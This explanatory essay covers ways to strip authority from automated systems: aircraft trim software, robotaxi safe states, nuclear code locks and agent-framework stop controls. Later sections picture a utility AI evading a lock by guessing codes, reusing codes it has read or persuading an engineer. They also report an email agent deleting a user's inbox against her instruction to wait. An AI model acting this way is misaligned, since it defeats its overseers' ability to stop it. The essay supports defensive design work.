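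Both airlines' aircraft also lacked a message that would have warned the pilots the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing had intended it as standard equipment, but the software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which about 20% of airlines had bought. Boeing discovered the fault in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety and scheduled a fix for 2020.

There was less dispute about Lion Air 610. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that KNKT listed nine contributing factors, with Boeing as the catalyst but not the only cause. Maintenance staff had fitted a faulty sensor, and the previous crew had not reported the most important facts. Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of accident investigation at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), was more critical. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*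 (2019) that the findings confirmed that Boeing had failed to ensure a safe design and the FAA's lack of oversight.

Better training would probably have saved some of these flights. But Boeing's design relied on pilots to recognise a fault, trim fully and flip a switch, so the designers had to predict correctly how pilots would perform under stress. Even the crew that succeeded had a third pilot watching, and they still turned MCAS back on once.

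### Giving MCAS less authority to begin with

Boeing's redesign kept MCAS but limited it in three ways, according to a company statement that Creedy reports. MCAS now compares both sensors and activates only if they agree. It responds once to a high angle of attack instead of repeatedly, and it can never move the stabiliser so far that the pilots can't overcome the effect by pulling on the column.

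The sensor comparison alone would have kept MCAS inactive on all three flights, because the sensors differed by 21 degrees or more. The other limits matter if the comparison fails. In the original version, MCAS could move the stabiliser about 2.5 units nose-down at a time, and could do so again five seconds after the pilots' last correction. Ethiopian 302 took off with the stabiliser at 5.6 units, so three such movements, with only very small corrections between them, could have moved it to the nose-down stop. A crew had to diagnose the fault and find the right switch while the aircraft became harder to hold.

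When MCAS can make only one movement of limited size, the pilots can counter even its worst effect by hand. They have minutes to diagnose the fault, and a crew that never thinks of the switch can still land. The waterworks gate applies the same idea in normal operation by preventing motors from running above their rated speed. If the AI can't set a dangerous pump speed, the night engineer doesn't have to cut it off within seconds.

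Such limits also restrict MCAS when the angle of attack really is too high. The designers could accept this because the aircraft flies without MCAS, as it did for almost an hour and a half on the way to Jakarta. A system whose full authority is sometimes essential would be harder to limit.

Commercial flights resumed in 2020. The return-to-service requirements that the FAA (2022) describes also included new display software, rerouted trim wiring, a test of the angle-of-attack sensors and revised crew procedures. None of these changes brought back a switch that cuts off only the automatic trim, so the MAX still relies on crews to trim the aircraft before they cut off the motor.

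### The Airbus protection without a switch

Comparing sensors is less useful when several fail in the same way. On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 was climbing on autopilot about 15 minutes after take-off when it pitched down and descended at up to 4,000 feet a minute. Ice had blocked two of its three angle-of-attack probes, according to AINonline's *Airbus AD Revisited* (2015). The crew stopped the descent at 27,000 feet, and none of the 109 people on board was hurt.

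The cause was *alpha protection*, a function of the flight computers that lowers the nose to keep the wing from losing lift. The European Aviation Safety Agency had described the hazard in an earlier directive, EASA (2014). If two or three probes stick at the same angle, the protection may activate, and the computers then lower the nose as the aircraft speeds up. The pilot may be unable to counter this even by pulling the sidestick, the Airbus equivalent of the control column, all the way back.

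Airbus had given crews no switch that turned off the protection itself. The emergency directive (EASA, 2014) was issued on 9 December, took effect two days later and covered the A318, A319, A320 and A321. AINonline's *EASA Issues AD for A320/330/340 Flight Manuals* (2014) describes the instruction to keep one air data reference on and turn the other two off. These units send the flight computers measurements such as airspeed and altitude. With only one unit on, the computers can't cross-check its measurements, so they switch to *alternate law*, a simpler set of control rules without this protection.

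*A320 OEB Blocked AOA probes* (2012), a pilots' forum thread, reproduces an earlier bulletin in which Airbus told crews to turn off two units for the rest of the flight to reach a flight-control mode called alternate law. This procedure removes the software's authority by taking away data, and one pilot in the thread reasonably asked what the point of it was. Lion Air 610's captain had done something similar by accident when he extended the flaps. In both cases the software lost its authority because the aircraft entered a mode in which the software's rule did not apply.

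A crew has to know a roundabout method like this beforehand, because it is hard to work out under pressure. It also disables more than it should. The Airbus pilots gave up two sources of flight data to get rid of one function, and AINonline notes that a risk of false stall warnings remained. Still, once the computers were in alternate law, the pilot could raise the nose with the sidestick. The MAX switches were far easier to find and understand, but a crew that used them too early had to trim the aircraft with a wheel it might not be able to turn.

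## Cruise robotaxis and the safe state that did harm

Pilots who cut off the 737 MAX's software could at least try to fly the aircraft themselves, but a robotaxi has no driver to take over. When it cannot continue, its own software usually has to bring it to a safe state. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian and stopped. It then set off again to pull over, as its designers intended after some kinds of collision. The pedestrian was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

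### The minimal risk condition

The car industry calls its safe state the *minimal risk condition*. The British standards body defined it in 2022 as a stable, stopped condition that a vehicle reaches to reduce the risk of a collision (BSI, *Minimal risk condition*). A vehicle enters this condition when it cannot or should not continue its trip, for instance because of a failed sensor or thick fog.

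The safety engineer Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, describe the state as the least risky one available in the circumstances, which may still be dangerous.

A car can reach a safe state by stopping in its lane or by pulling over. Pulling over gets it out of traffic, but the car has to steer and detect cyclists and the edge of the road. Stopping in its lane requires little more than brakes, but leaves an obstacle in the road. Cruise therefore ranked faults by how much driving ability the car had left. With the two mildest kinds, the car could finish its shift or its current trip. With the third, it pulled over somewhere safe. If part of the main driving system failed, a secondary system slowed the car gradually while steering it away from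 places such as intersections. If the main system failed completely, the car braked quickly in its lane.

Cruise's cars had a separate procedure for collisions. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a collision detection program decided whether the car should pull over or stay put, based on what it had hit, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. Industry standards gave designers little help with such choices. The international standard for these manoeuvres, ISO (2024), classifies them but does not cover the decision to start one, because companies have not agreed on how to classify the causes.

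### Nine seconds on Fifth Street

The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the collision at Cruise's request, relying on the company's data. Its redacted review is part of a regulatory filing by Cruise (2024). Koopman worked from the same documents and was more critical.

At about 9:29 p.m., the empty robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light at Market Street. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and paused in the other. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) without braking, and its driver later fled.

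| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian; the robotaxi is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane; the robotaxi is about 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) short of the point where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi, now at 19.1 mph, begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
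| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel sensors triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, about 20 feet further on |

The two accounts differ over the first impact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. Koopman replies that the robotaxi had tracked the pedestrian as she stopped in the next lane and could have treated that as a warning. Exponent also calculated that braking at the moment she landed would have prevented contact.

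They agree about the pull-over. Exponent wrote that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### Why the car moved again

The collision program used the positions of nearby objects just before the impact to determine where it had occurred. The pedestrian was so close to the front of the car that its lidars, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The program therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It treated this as less severe than a frontal impact, so it ordered a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop.

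The car was already in the outermost lane, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place. With a correct map, the car would presumably have stayed where it was despite the first error.

The harm came from the software's error about where the pedestrian was. The software did allow for having hit a person, because after a collision it treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible person, and it chose to pull over on that basis. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified or tracked them.

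The program made the car pull over, which was a new driving task, just after the car's information about its surroundings had proved wrong. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a paper on remote driving, argues that a manoeuvre made without analysing the surroundings should not be called minimal-risk. The Cruise car did analyse its surroundings, but its analysis was wrong. The waterworks would have the same weakness if the AI chose the emergency pump schedule itself, using the pressure gauge that had caused the alarm.

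A cruder check ended the manoeuvre. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the software classed this as a vehicle fault and stopped the car. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). The check had no information about the pedestrian, but it did not depend on the lidar tracks or the map, so errors in them could not affect it. A fallback that involves movement needs at least one independent check that can interrupt it.

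Cruise also had remote staff in Arizona who could have intervened. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it had paused for only a twentieth of a second and was already pulling over by then. Eight minutes after the impact, emergency crews at the scene asked the remote staff to keep the car where it was. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging.

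Koopman suspects that Cruise's designers wanted to clear the road quickly because the public had criticised the company for leaving stranded cars in traffic. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes how, that August, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach, clustered in the traffic lanes of a neighbourhood with narrow streets and unable to move out of the way. Koopman is guessing at the designers' motive, but Cruise was under real public pressure, which favoured moving a car over letting it wait.

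### The recall and the suspended permits

On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. According to Cruise, one of the DMV's stated reasons was that the company had not disclosed the pull-over and the dragging at a meeting the morning after the collision. Cruise's lawyers found that staff had played, or tried to play, a full video to regulators but had not pointed out the dragging, and that poor internet connections had probably disrupted the video in three meetings.

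Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, 24 days after the collision, and later stopped its supervised and manual driving too. Koopman argues that it should have paused sooner. During those weeks the company searched its driving records and ran simulations, and it used the results to estimate that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

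In November Cruise recalled 950 copies of the software. The update changed the collision detection program so that the car would have stayed still on 2 October. It fixed a known error, but software still selected the safe state and could misread a different collision.

The suspension removed the cars' permission to make driverless trips in California, and it did not depend on finding the error. It left the software intact, so engineers could keep studying and correcting it. The fleet never regained its former role. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that the loss of the permit eventually led Cruise to cease operations.

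### When a whole fleet stops

Two years after the Cruise accident, driverless cars waiting for human help helped to jam the same city. The obvious lesson from Cruise, that a car in doubt should stay still and wait for a person, therefore carries its own risk.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area (Jacobs, *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars blocked streets while they waited. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi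 risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also disrupted mobile networks, which can cut a car off from the remote staff it is waiting for.

Such a backlog can build up quickly, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose ten staff can each answer two requests a minute, or 20 in total. On an ordinary day, each of 800 cars requests help once every two hours of driving. That makes about seven requests a minute, which staff answer easily. In a blackout, each car requests help once every ten minutes of driving, or 80 requests a minute across the fleet at first. The queue grows until only 200 cars are moving, because 200 cars make just the 20 requests a minute that staff can answer. The other 600 wait at intersections for about half an hour each.

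Waiting for a person after a collision is still a sound rule, because collisions usually involve one car at a time. A blackout affects every car in the area, so a company has to decide how many staff to have on call for its worst hour, or which decisions the cars can make without them. Waymo chose to change its software so that its cars would cross intersections more decisively where the traffic lights are out, which shortens the queue of requests to staff but removes some human checks.

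During the blackout, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. Service resumed the next day. Pulling over was a better safe state than stopping at an intersection, but it required cars that could still drive and receive instructions.

A larger stoppage happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when more than 100 robotaxis run by the internet company Baidu halted because of what police called a "system malfunction". Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars stopped without pulling over, some of them in the middle lanes of elevated ring roads, where passengers were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides. In one car, a screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in five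 minutes, but nobody came, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026). Police reported no injuries, although some passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026).

An engineer assessing just one of these cars might have accepted stopping in lane with hazard lights on as a last resort. When a hundred cars stop, the recovery crews become the bottleneck, and the cars may block the roads the crews need. Even one car stopped in the wrong place can do serious harm. Tandon and colleagues cite a robotaxi that stopped near a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas, in 2026 and obstructed an ambulance until emergency workers steered it away by hand.

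### California's orders to leave an area

California now lets emergency officials take away a fleet's permission to drive in a particular area. An official sends the company an *emergency geofencing message* marking the area, and the company must direct its cars to leave and stay out. The DMV adopted the rules on 28 April 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

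The state's Vehicle Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, gives the company two minutes to issue its instruction. SFist (2026) instead describes this as a deadline for the cars to clear the area, but a car in heavy traffic may take much longer to get out. Companies must also answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

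This is a partial deauthorisation, limited by place. The cars lose permission to operate around a burning building but can carry passengers elsewhere. They must still be able to drive, because a car that lost all authority at once would become another obstacle for the fire engines.

The order therefore works only if the driving software carries it out. The official sends the message to the company, which sends it to each car, and it fails if the radio link is down or the car is already stuck. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that on 4 July, three days after the rules took effect, Waymo cars sat in San Francisco's holiday traffic until their batteries ran out, and then blocked it for hours. A geofencing message could not have moved these cars because their batteries were dead.

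For cars that do not leave, the Vehicle Code requires an override system that lets police and firefighters immobilise a vehicle or make it move. People at the scene can then control the car without waiting for the company. The override also creates a new way to control the car, which the manufacturer has to protect from misuse.

The DMV can apply similar limits for longer. It can restrict a company's fleet size, service area or speed, or the weather its cars may drive in. After a fault like Cruise's, it could restrict the dangerous part of a service without suspending all of it.

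### Choosing a safe state in advance

Someone other than the system under suspicion should choose its safe state. Engineers can make most of that choice beforehand, as they did with the pump schedule, and leave unusual cases to a person. But Kröger and Brettin warn that a remote operator may go suddenly from idleness to an emergency, perhaps with several vehicles to look after and incomplete data, and is then likely to make mistakes. The design also needs a default for the time before anyone answers. On a city street after a collision, that default should be to stay still. The choice is harder on a fast road, where a stationary car may cause another collision.

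Anyone choosing a safe state also has to specify what the system must know before it moves anything. Koopman proposes that after a collision, a car should not move until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath it. Cruise's software lost track of the pedestrian but moved the car anyway, relying on a wrong position. Similarly, in the waterworks, a controller that has lost its tank reading should not start a pump that could overfill the tank.

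A safe state needs a time limit and a procedure for leaving it. European Union rules let a fully automated vehicle leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. ISO's standard always requires a person to take part. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules for removing a car from the road when its fault persists. Designers also need to know how long the system can stay in that state without help. A parked robotaxi can wait until its battery runs down, but one stopped on a ring road needs rescuing within minutes. The city's fixed pump schedule might work for a week of ordinary weather but fail on the second day of a heatwave.

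Finally, designers have to plan for every unit entering the safe state together. If one pump controller switches to the fixed schedule after a minute without a valid command, no harm is done. But when the AI's network link fails, forty stations may switch in the same second, and if the schedule calls for their pumps to run, the motors starting together could overload the electricity supply. Waymo reduced a similar problem by recalling its cars in waves. Pump controllers can stagger their starts without any communication if each one drops the AI's last command immediately but waits a different number of seconds before starting its own motor.

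## The code locks on nuclear weapons

The soldiers who guard and carry American nuclear weapons cannot arm them until they receive a code from further up the chain of command, whereas a robotaxi has permission to drive until someone withdraws it. The code opens a lock called a *permissive action link* (PAL). *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, defines a PAL as a device that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code.

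Permissive action links (PALs) are the most developed example of separating possession of a dangerous device from authority to use it. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory but could not operate the weapons, because Russia controlled the electronic locks and command system they depended on. The American government keeps the internal workings of PALs secret, but it has published a good deal about why it adopted them and what rules it follows.

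### Kennedy's order of June 1962

By the early 1960s the United States had placed nuclear weapons with NATO forces across Europe, including on allied fighter-bombers. A congressional committee asked whether the country had legally "lost possession" of those weapons, according to a National Security Archive briefing that OpEdNews republished. Another fear was that front-line commanders would fire them on their own initiative if a stronger conventional army overran their positions.

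The military also stood to gain from a lock. Bellovin (2004) explains in *The secret code is 00000000* that the Pentagon wanted small nuclear weapons close to the West German border, where an invading army might capture them. Neither the invaders nor a desperate junior officer could use a locked weapon without the code.

The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains President Kennedy's order and the memo behind it, by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four things a lock might achieve, in order of technical difficulty. It could stop a single deranged person, satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops during a crisis or battle, or keep a weapon useless after an organised group or a foreign power had seized it. He thought existing measures already achieved the first,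 at least in part. The last would be impossible until engineers could build a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

Wiesner estimated the cost of five programmes. The smallest, at about $3 million, covered missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft kept ready for take-off. The largest, at about $23 million, covered all the weapons sent to the European theatre, including those with American units. Kennedy chose the largest on 6 June 1962. The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the work ahead of other programmes.

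Many officers disliked the idea. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and officials gave the lock a less restrictive-sounding name, hoping to placate them. Installing the locks took decades. In 1974 the defense secretary found that various short-range weapons still had no PAL, and the Navy's weapons got theirs only in the 1990s.

The first electromechanical locks took a four-digit code, and a later version let an aircraft's crew enter it from the cockpit. Designers then lengthened the code to six digits and made the lock stop accepting codes after a limited number of wrong tries. The most recent publicly described type has a twelve-digit code and disables the weapon after repeated wrong entries.

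### Ten tries at a million codes

A six-digit code has a million possible values. Someone who knows nothing about it and makes ten different guesses has 10 chances in 1,000,000, or one in 100,000. If the lock allows unlimited attempts, success is certain, and the only question is how long it takes. At one guess a second, trying every code takes less than twelve days, and the right one will turn up after about six days on average. Software is much faster:

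| Code length | Chance of success in ten tries | Time to try every code at 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 1 in 1,000 | 10 seconds |
| 6 digits | 1 in 100,000 | about 17 minutes |
| 12 digits | 1 in 100 billion | about 32 years |

A longer code without a limit protects only against a guesser whose speed the designer has estimated correctly. The limit works at any speed.

Limiting the number of tries works less well when many locks share a code. Suppose the waterworks has forty pumping stations, all with the same six-digit code, and each allows ten tries. A guesser can then try 400 different codes, which raises the chance of finding the right one to one in 2,500, and a correct guess at one station also opens the other thirty-nine. If every station has its own code, the chance of opening at least one is about the same, but a correct guess opens only one station.

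The arithmetic also assumes that the code is random and that the guesser has no clues. Some early combination locks let two people each hold half the combination. Someone who knows three digits of a six-digit code has only 1,000 possibilities left, so ten tries give a 1 in 100 chance of guessing it. Neither person can simply enter the full code, but each is much more likely than a stranger to guess it.

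### Where the lock, the code and the people are

A permissive action link (PAL) is part of the weapon and sits inside its tamper-resistant barrier. Bellovin contrasts this with a coded system on a missile, which controls the launch but doesn't protect a warhead that someone has removed. Wiesner had already recommended building an electronic lock into all future weapons. Some weapons now also have a system that automatically damages critical parts when it detects an attempt to reach them, and some have a separate system that lets a person disable the weapon without an explosion.

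In the waterworks, the pump corresponds to the weapon, and the AI to the soldiers holding the weapon. The lock therefore belongs in the pump controller, where it covers every route a command can take. The controller should be unable to accept outside commands without the lock, so that if someone removes it, the pump can only follow its fixed schedule. A weapon can be allowed to stop working when someone tampers with it, but the pump has to keep supplying water to the city's hospitals.

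The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, says only that PALs "delay" deliberate unauthorised acts. The department's current rules, *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), define "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it will not happen. The delay is useful if someone responds during it. The handbook requires security forces to regain control of a lost weapon immediately, and a pump controller that has received several wrong codes should likewise alert an engineer, who can find out who sent them.

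The code is kept away from the people who hold the weapon. Crews of land-based missiles, submarines and strategic bombers must all receive a code from outside once the president has authorised an attack. For weapons that allied forces would deliver, the 1996 manual describes two chains of command. NATO commanders send the mission order to the allied unit, and American commanders send the release order to the American unit that has custody. The American unit hands over the weapon only when both orders have arrived.

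The *two-person rule* also requires at least two approved people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to recognise a wrong or unauthorised action. The requirement to know the task is easy to overlook. If the city required two signatures to restore the AI's authority, but one came from a manager who could not read the test results, only the other signer could catch a mistake.

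Codes also have to change when an officer who knows one leaves, or when a crisis in which a commander released one has passed, because nobody can make a person forget a code. Since 2001 American forces have had a code management system, software and equipment that make recoding and locking weapons quicker and simpler. Speed matters most when many units share a code, because the old code works on each unit until staff change it. A waterworks that had to send a technician to change the code on each controller would be exposed for days.

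Equipment that can change every code is a tempting target, because whoever controls it can open all the locks or shut out everyone else. The 2024 rules explicitly cover unauthorised access by "physical or digital means". According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the standards had not changed in substance since 1960.

### Locking out the rightful user

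Nuclear weapons specialists call their central requirement the "always/never rule": a weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never at any other time. Every lock makes "never" more likely and "always" somewhat less likely. Wiesner acknowledged that a weapon would not work if its code failed to arrive, but he argued that the order to fire had to reach the unit anyway, so the code could travel with it. If circumstances required, the president could also release the codes to the American custodians in the field, which would restore the readiness that existed before the locks.

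The first part of this answer is good, but the second removes much of the protection, because the crises and battles in which a president would release the codes early are the ones in which Wiesner wanted the locks to prevent unauthorised use. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, similarly criticises present arrangements, arguing that the safeguards focus on the period before the president authorises anything and that the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike.

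The limit on wrong tries also lets anyone who can reach the lock shut out the rightful user by entering ten wrong codes. This may be tolerable for a nuclear weapon, since guards surround it and the country has others. At the waterworks, a program that kept sending an expired code could use up the tries at all forty stations in a few seconds, leaving the engineers unable to change a pump's speed.

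A growing delay is gentler than a permanent block. If the wait starts at one second and doubles after each wrong code, an engineer who mistypes three times loses seven seconds, while a guesser who enters twenty wrong codes waits about twelve days in total. But the guesser's delay also holds up the engineer, unless the controller counts failures separately for each route or has a local keypad that the delay does not affect. Such a keypad would need to be behind a locked door, because it would be the easiest way in.

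A user may also distrust whoever supplies the lock. When American officials considered sharing PAL technology with Pakistan, the Pakistanis worried that it would contain a hidden "kill-switch". A city that buys its pump controllers abroad could reasonably worry that someone else knows a code that stops them.

### Eight zeros

The best-known story about nuclear codes concerns users who feared being locked out. Kennedy's order covered weapons in NATO, so it left out the Minuteman, a long-range missile in silos in the United States. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on adding a lock to the missile until a feasibility report was ready. The Minuteman later got a coded lock, but it was on the launch system, so Bellovin objects to calling it a PAL.

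Bruce Blair served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, according to the National Park Service, and was a Minuteman launch officer. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) wrote that the missile force's operator, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), had quietly set the locks to eight zeros because it worried more about a delayed wartime launch than an unauthorised one. Under the launch checklist, crews had to make sure that nobody had dialled any digit other than zero. Robert McNamara, who believed that as defense secretary he had personally ensured that the locks were installed, was "absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told him.

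Ten years later the House Armed Services Committee asked the Air Force about this. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports the Air Force's reply that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman. The Air Force added that a launch takes two steps, enabling the missile and then sending it a launch command from two control centres, with codes that the centres do not store. Blair called the response misleading at best, according to Commonplace Facts (2020), a history blog.

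Blair (2015) replied by citing Air Force manuals. The 1973 edition gives eight zeros as the normal setting of the code dials, and its launch checklist has no step for entering anything else. In the 1978 edition, the crew has to insert an unlock code. Between the two editions, according to SAC's official history for 1977, the command decided to remove the enabling code from the launch centre to end its "independent launch capability". After that, crews received the code with the launch order.

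This is strong evidence for Blair's main point. If SAC had to remove the code from the launch centre in 1977, the crews had everything the lock required until then. It is less certain that the code was all zeros. The 1973 manual also mentions a "secure code" that became available when a crew member turned a switch, so the working code may have been inside the equipment, with zeros as the dials' resting position. The Air Force's denial would then be literally true, but the lock still would not have stopped the crew.

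Bellovin is not surprised by the zeros, because he thinks PALs were meant for captured weapons and had nothing to do with America's own launch officers. Capture was probably the main concern, but Wiesner's list also included deranged individuals and unauthorised use by American troops, and Kennedy chose a programme that put locks on American units' weapons too.

The 1977 change came partly from an effort to save money. SAC wanted to use fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one crew member sleep on duty. That weakened the two-person rule, and the new lock was meant to compensate. In 2004 Blair linked the change to a 1977 article he co-wrote about terrorists seizing missiles, and Bellovin also gives the article some credit. Both explanations may be right.

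McNamara's mistake is easy to repeat. He knew that the locks were in place, and an equipment inspection would have confirmed it. To find the problem, someone had to ask whether the crew could launch without receiving anything from outside. The equivalent test at the waterworks is to send a controller a command without the code, then one with the factory's default code, and see whether the pump responds. If engineers have set every code to zeros, the city should also find out why. They may have waited an hour for the right code during the last storm, and a stricter password rule would not fix the delay.

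### A code the AI has already read

Designers of permissive action links (PALs) have to consider what people might do to the weapon, but the weapon itself does not try to get around the lock. An AI cut off from the pumps may try other codes or look for another way to reach them. A lock inside the pump controller also blocks commands sent through the back-up radio modem, but it does not help if the AI persuades an engineer to unlock it with the code.

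The AI may also have the code already. Missile crews receive theirs only with a launch order, whereas the water AI sends commands every few minutes and needs working authority all day. While working, it may read configuration files, maintenance tickets and engineers' messages, any of which could contain a code. A limit of ten tries does not stop an AI that has the right code. After a lock-out, staff should assume that the AI has every code it could have read, which is one reason to replace the digital keys it held. They should also enter the new codes somewhere it cannot observe, such as a keypad at the station, and keep them out of the shared folder.

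The two-person rule needs adjusting too. The military screens people before letting them near nuclear weapons, keeps evaluating them afterwards, and relies on two of them being unlikely to make the same mistake or share the same plan. Two copies of one AI model don't provide the same protection, because whatever misleads one will probably mislead the other. If the city lets an AI check requests to restore authority, two people should still have to approve them.

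A nuclear weapon can stay locked for its whole life and still serve its purpose, so designers can choose severe responses, such as disabling the weapon after a few wrong codes. The water AI is useful only while it has authority, so the city loses that benefit whenever a lock engages unnecessarily. The nearest equivalent to a PAL would be a controller that needs a fresh code from the city's gate every hour and returns to the fixed schedule when none arrives. Operators could then take away the AI's authority by withholding the next code, even if they could no longer reach the station. They would have to accept a delay of up to an hour and an occasional night on the fixed schedule because a code was lost in transit.

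## Tests of whether agent frameworks stop when told to

An AI agent framework is software that runs tools, such as a program that pays refunds, for a language model and gives the model the results. Most frameworks offer three ways to interrupt this work. An *approval pause* holds a sensitive action until a person approves or rejects it. *Cancellation* ends a task that is already running, and a *timeout* ends one that takes too long.

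All three remove some of the agent's control authority and leave its core alone. But they are part of the same software that carries out the agent's requests, whereas the lock on a nuclear weapon sits inside the weapon. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks and found that in every one, an action could still take effect after one of these controls had supposedly stopped it.

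### A stop sent as a message

People can also tell an agent to stop without using any of these controls. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, tried this in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini. She had asked it to check her inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but it started deleting emails from her real inbox, which was larger.

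Yue wrote on X, "I couldn't stop it from my phone," and said she had to run to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails* reproduces her post. Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune that it deleted the entire inbox, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails.

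According to the database, Yue said the agent lost her instruction to wait during *context compaction*. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. Her instruction was presumably in the older part, and the summary left it out. She called the episode a "rookie mistake", but it's an easy one to make. The test inbox was probably too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of testing would not have revealed the problem.

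In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design rules for the software around a model, Joshi (2026) proposes restoring standing rules from their original source each time the conversation is summarised. That might have preserved Yue's instruction, but the model could still have ignored it. If the delete tool had required approval, the software would have paused each deletion regardless of what the conversation contained.

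A test of a stop message also has to check what the agent does next, because an agent can acknowledge the message and carry on. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) sends a halt notice to a model that is checking a server. The test counts the model as having stopped only if the model runs no further commands, and scores separately whether its final message mentions the halt.

### Six frameworks and no AI model

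Khan, an independent researcher in London, tested the stop controls in LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. These six frameworks schedule work in several quite different ways, so a failure common to all of them is unlikely to be one programmer's mistake.

Each test program was the smallest workflow that could exhibit one particular failure, with ordinary functions in place of an AI model's requests. Leaving out the model made the results repeatable. It was also appropriate because a stop control should work whatever the model requests. Instead of sending an email, a tool added a line to a log, so Khan could see exactly when each action took effect and how many times.

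Before running the tests, Khan fixed four conditions that a framework should meet:

- During an approval pause, no action that needs approval takes effect before the decision.
- A rejected action never takes effect.
- When a paused task resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
- After the framework has reported a cancellation or timeout, nothing further from that task takes effect.

An action takes effect when the tool can no longer take it back, for example when it hands an email over for delivery.

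No framework formally promises all this. Khan inferred the conditions from the controls' names and from what developers read about them. For example, LangChain, which develops LangGraph, says in *Interrupts* that an approval pause suspends "graph execution", and "graph" is LangGraph's term for a whole workflow.

### Four ways to act after a stop

Suppose the waterworks uses an agent to handle complaints about bills. The agent requests a refund, which a manager must approve, and at the same time requests an email telling the customer that the refund is on its way. The framework holds the refund but sends the email. The manager then rejects the refund, but the customer has already been told it is coming.

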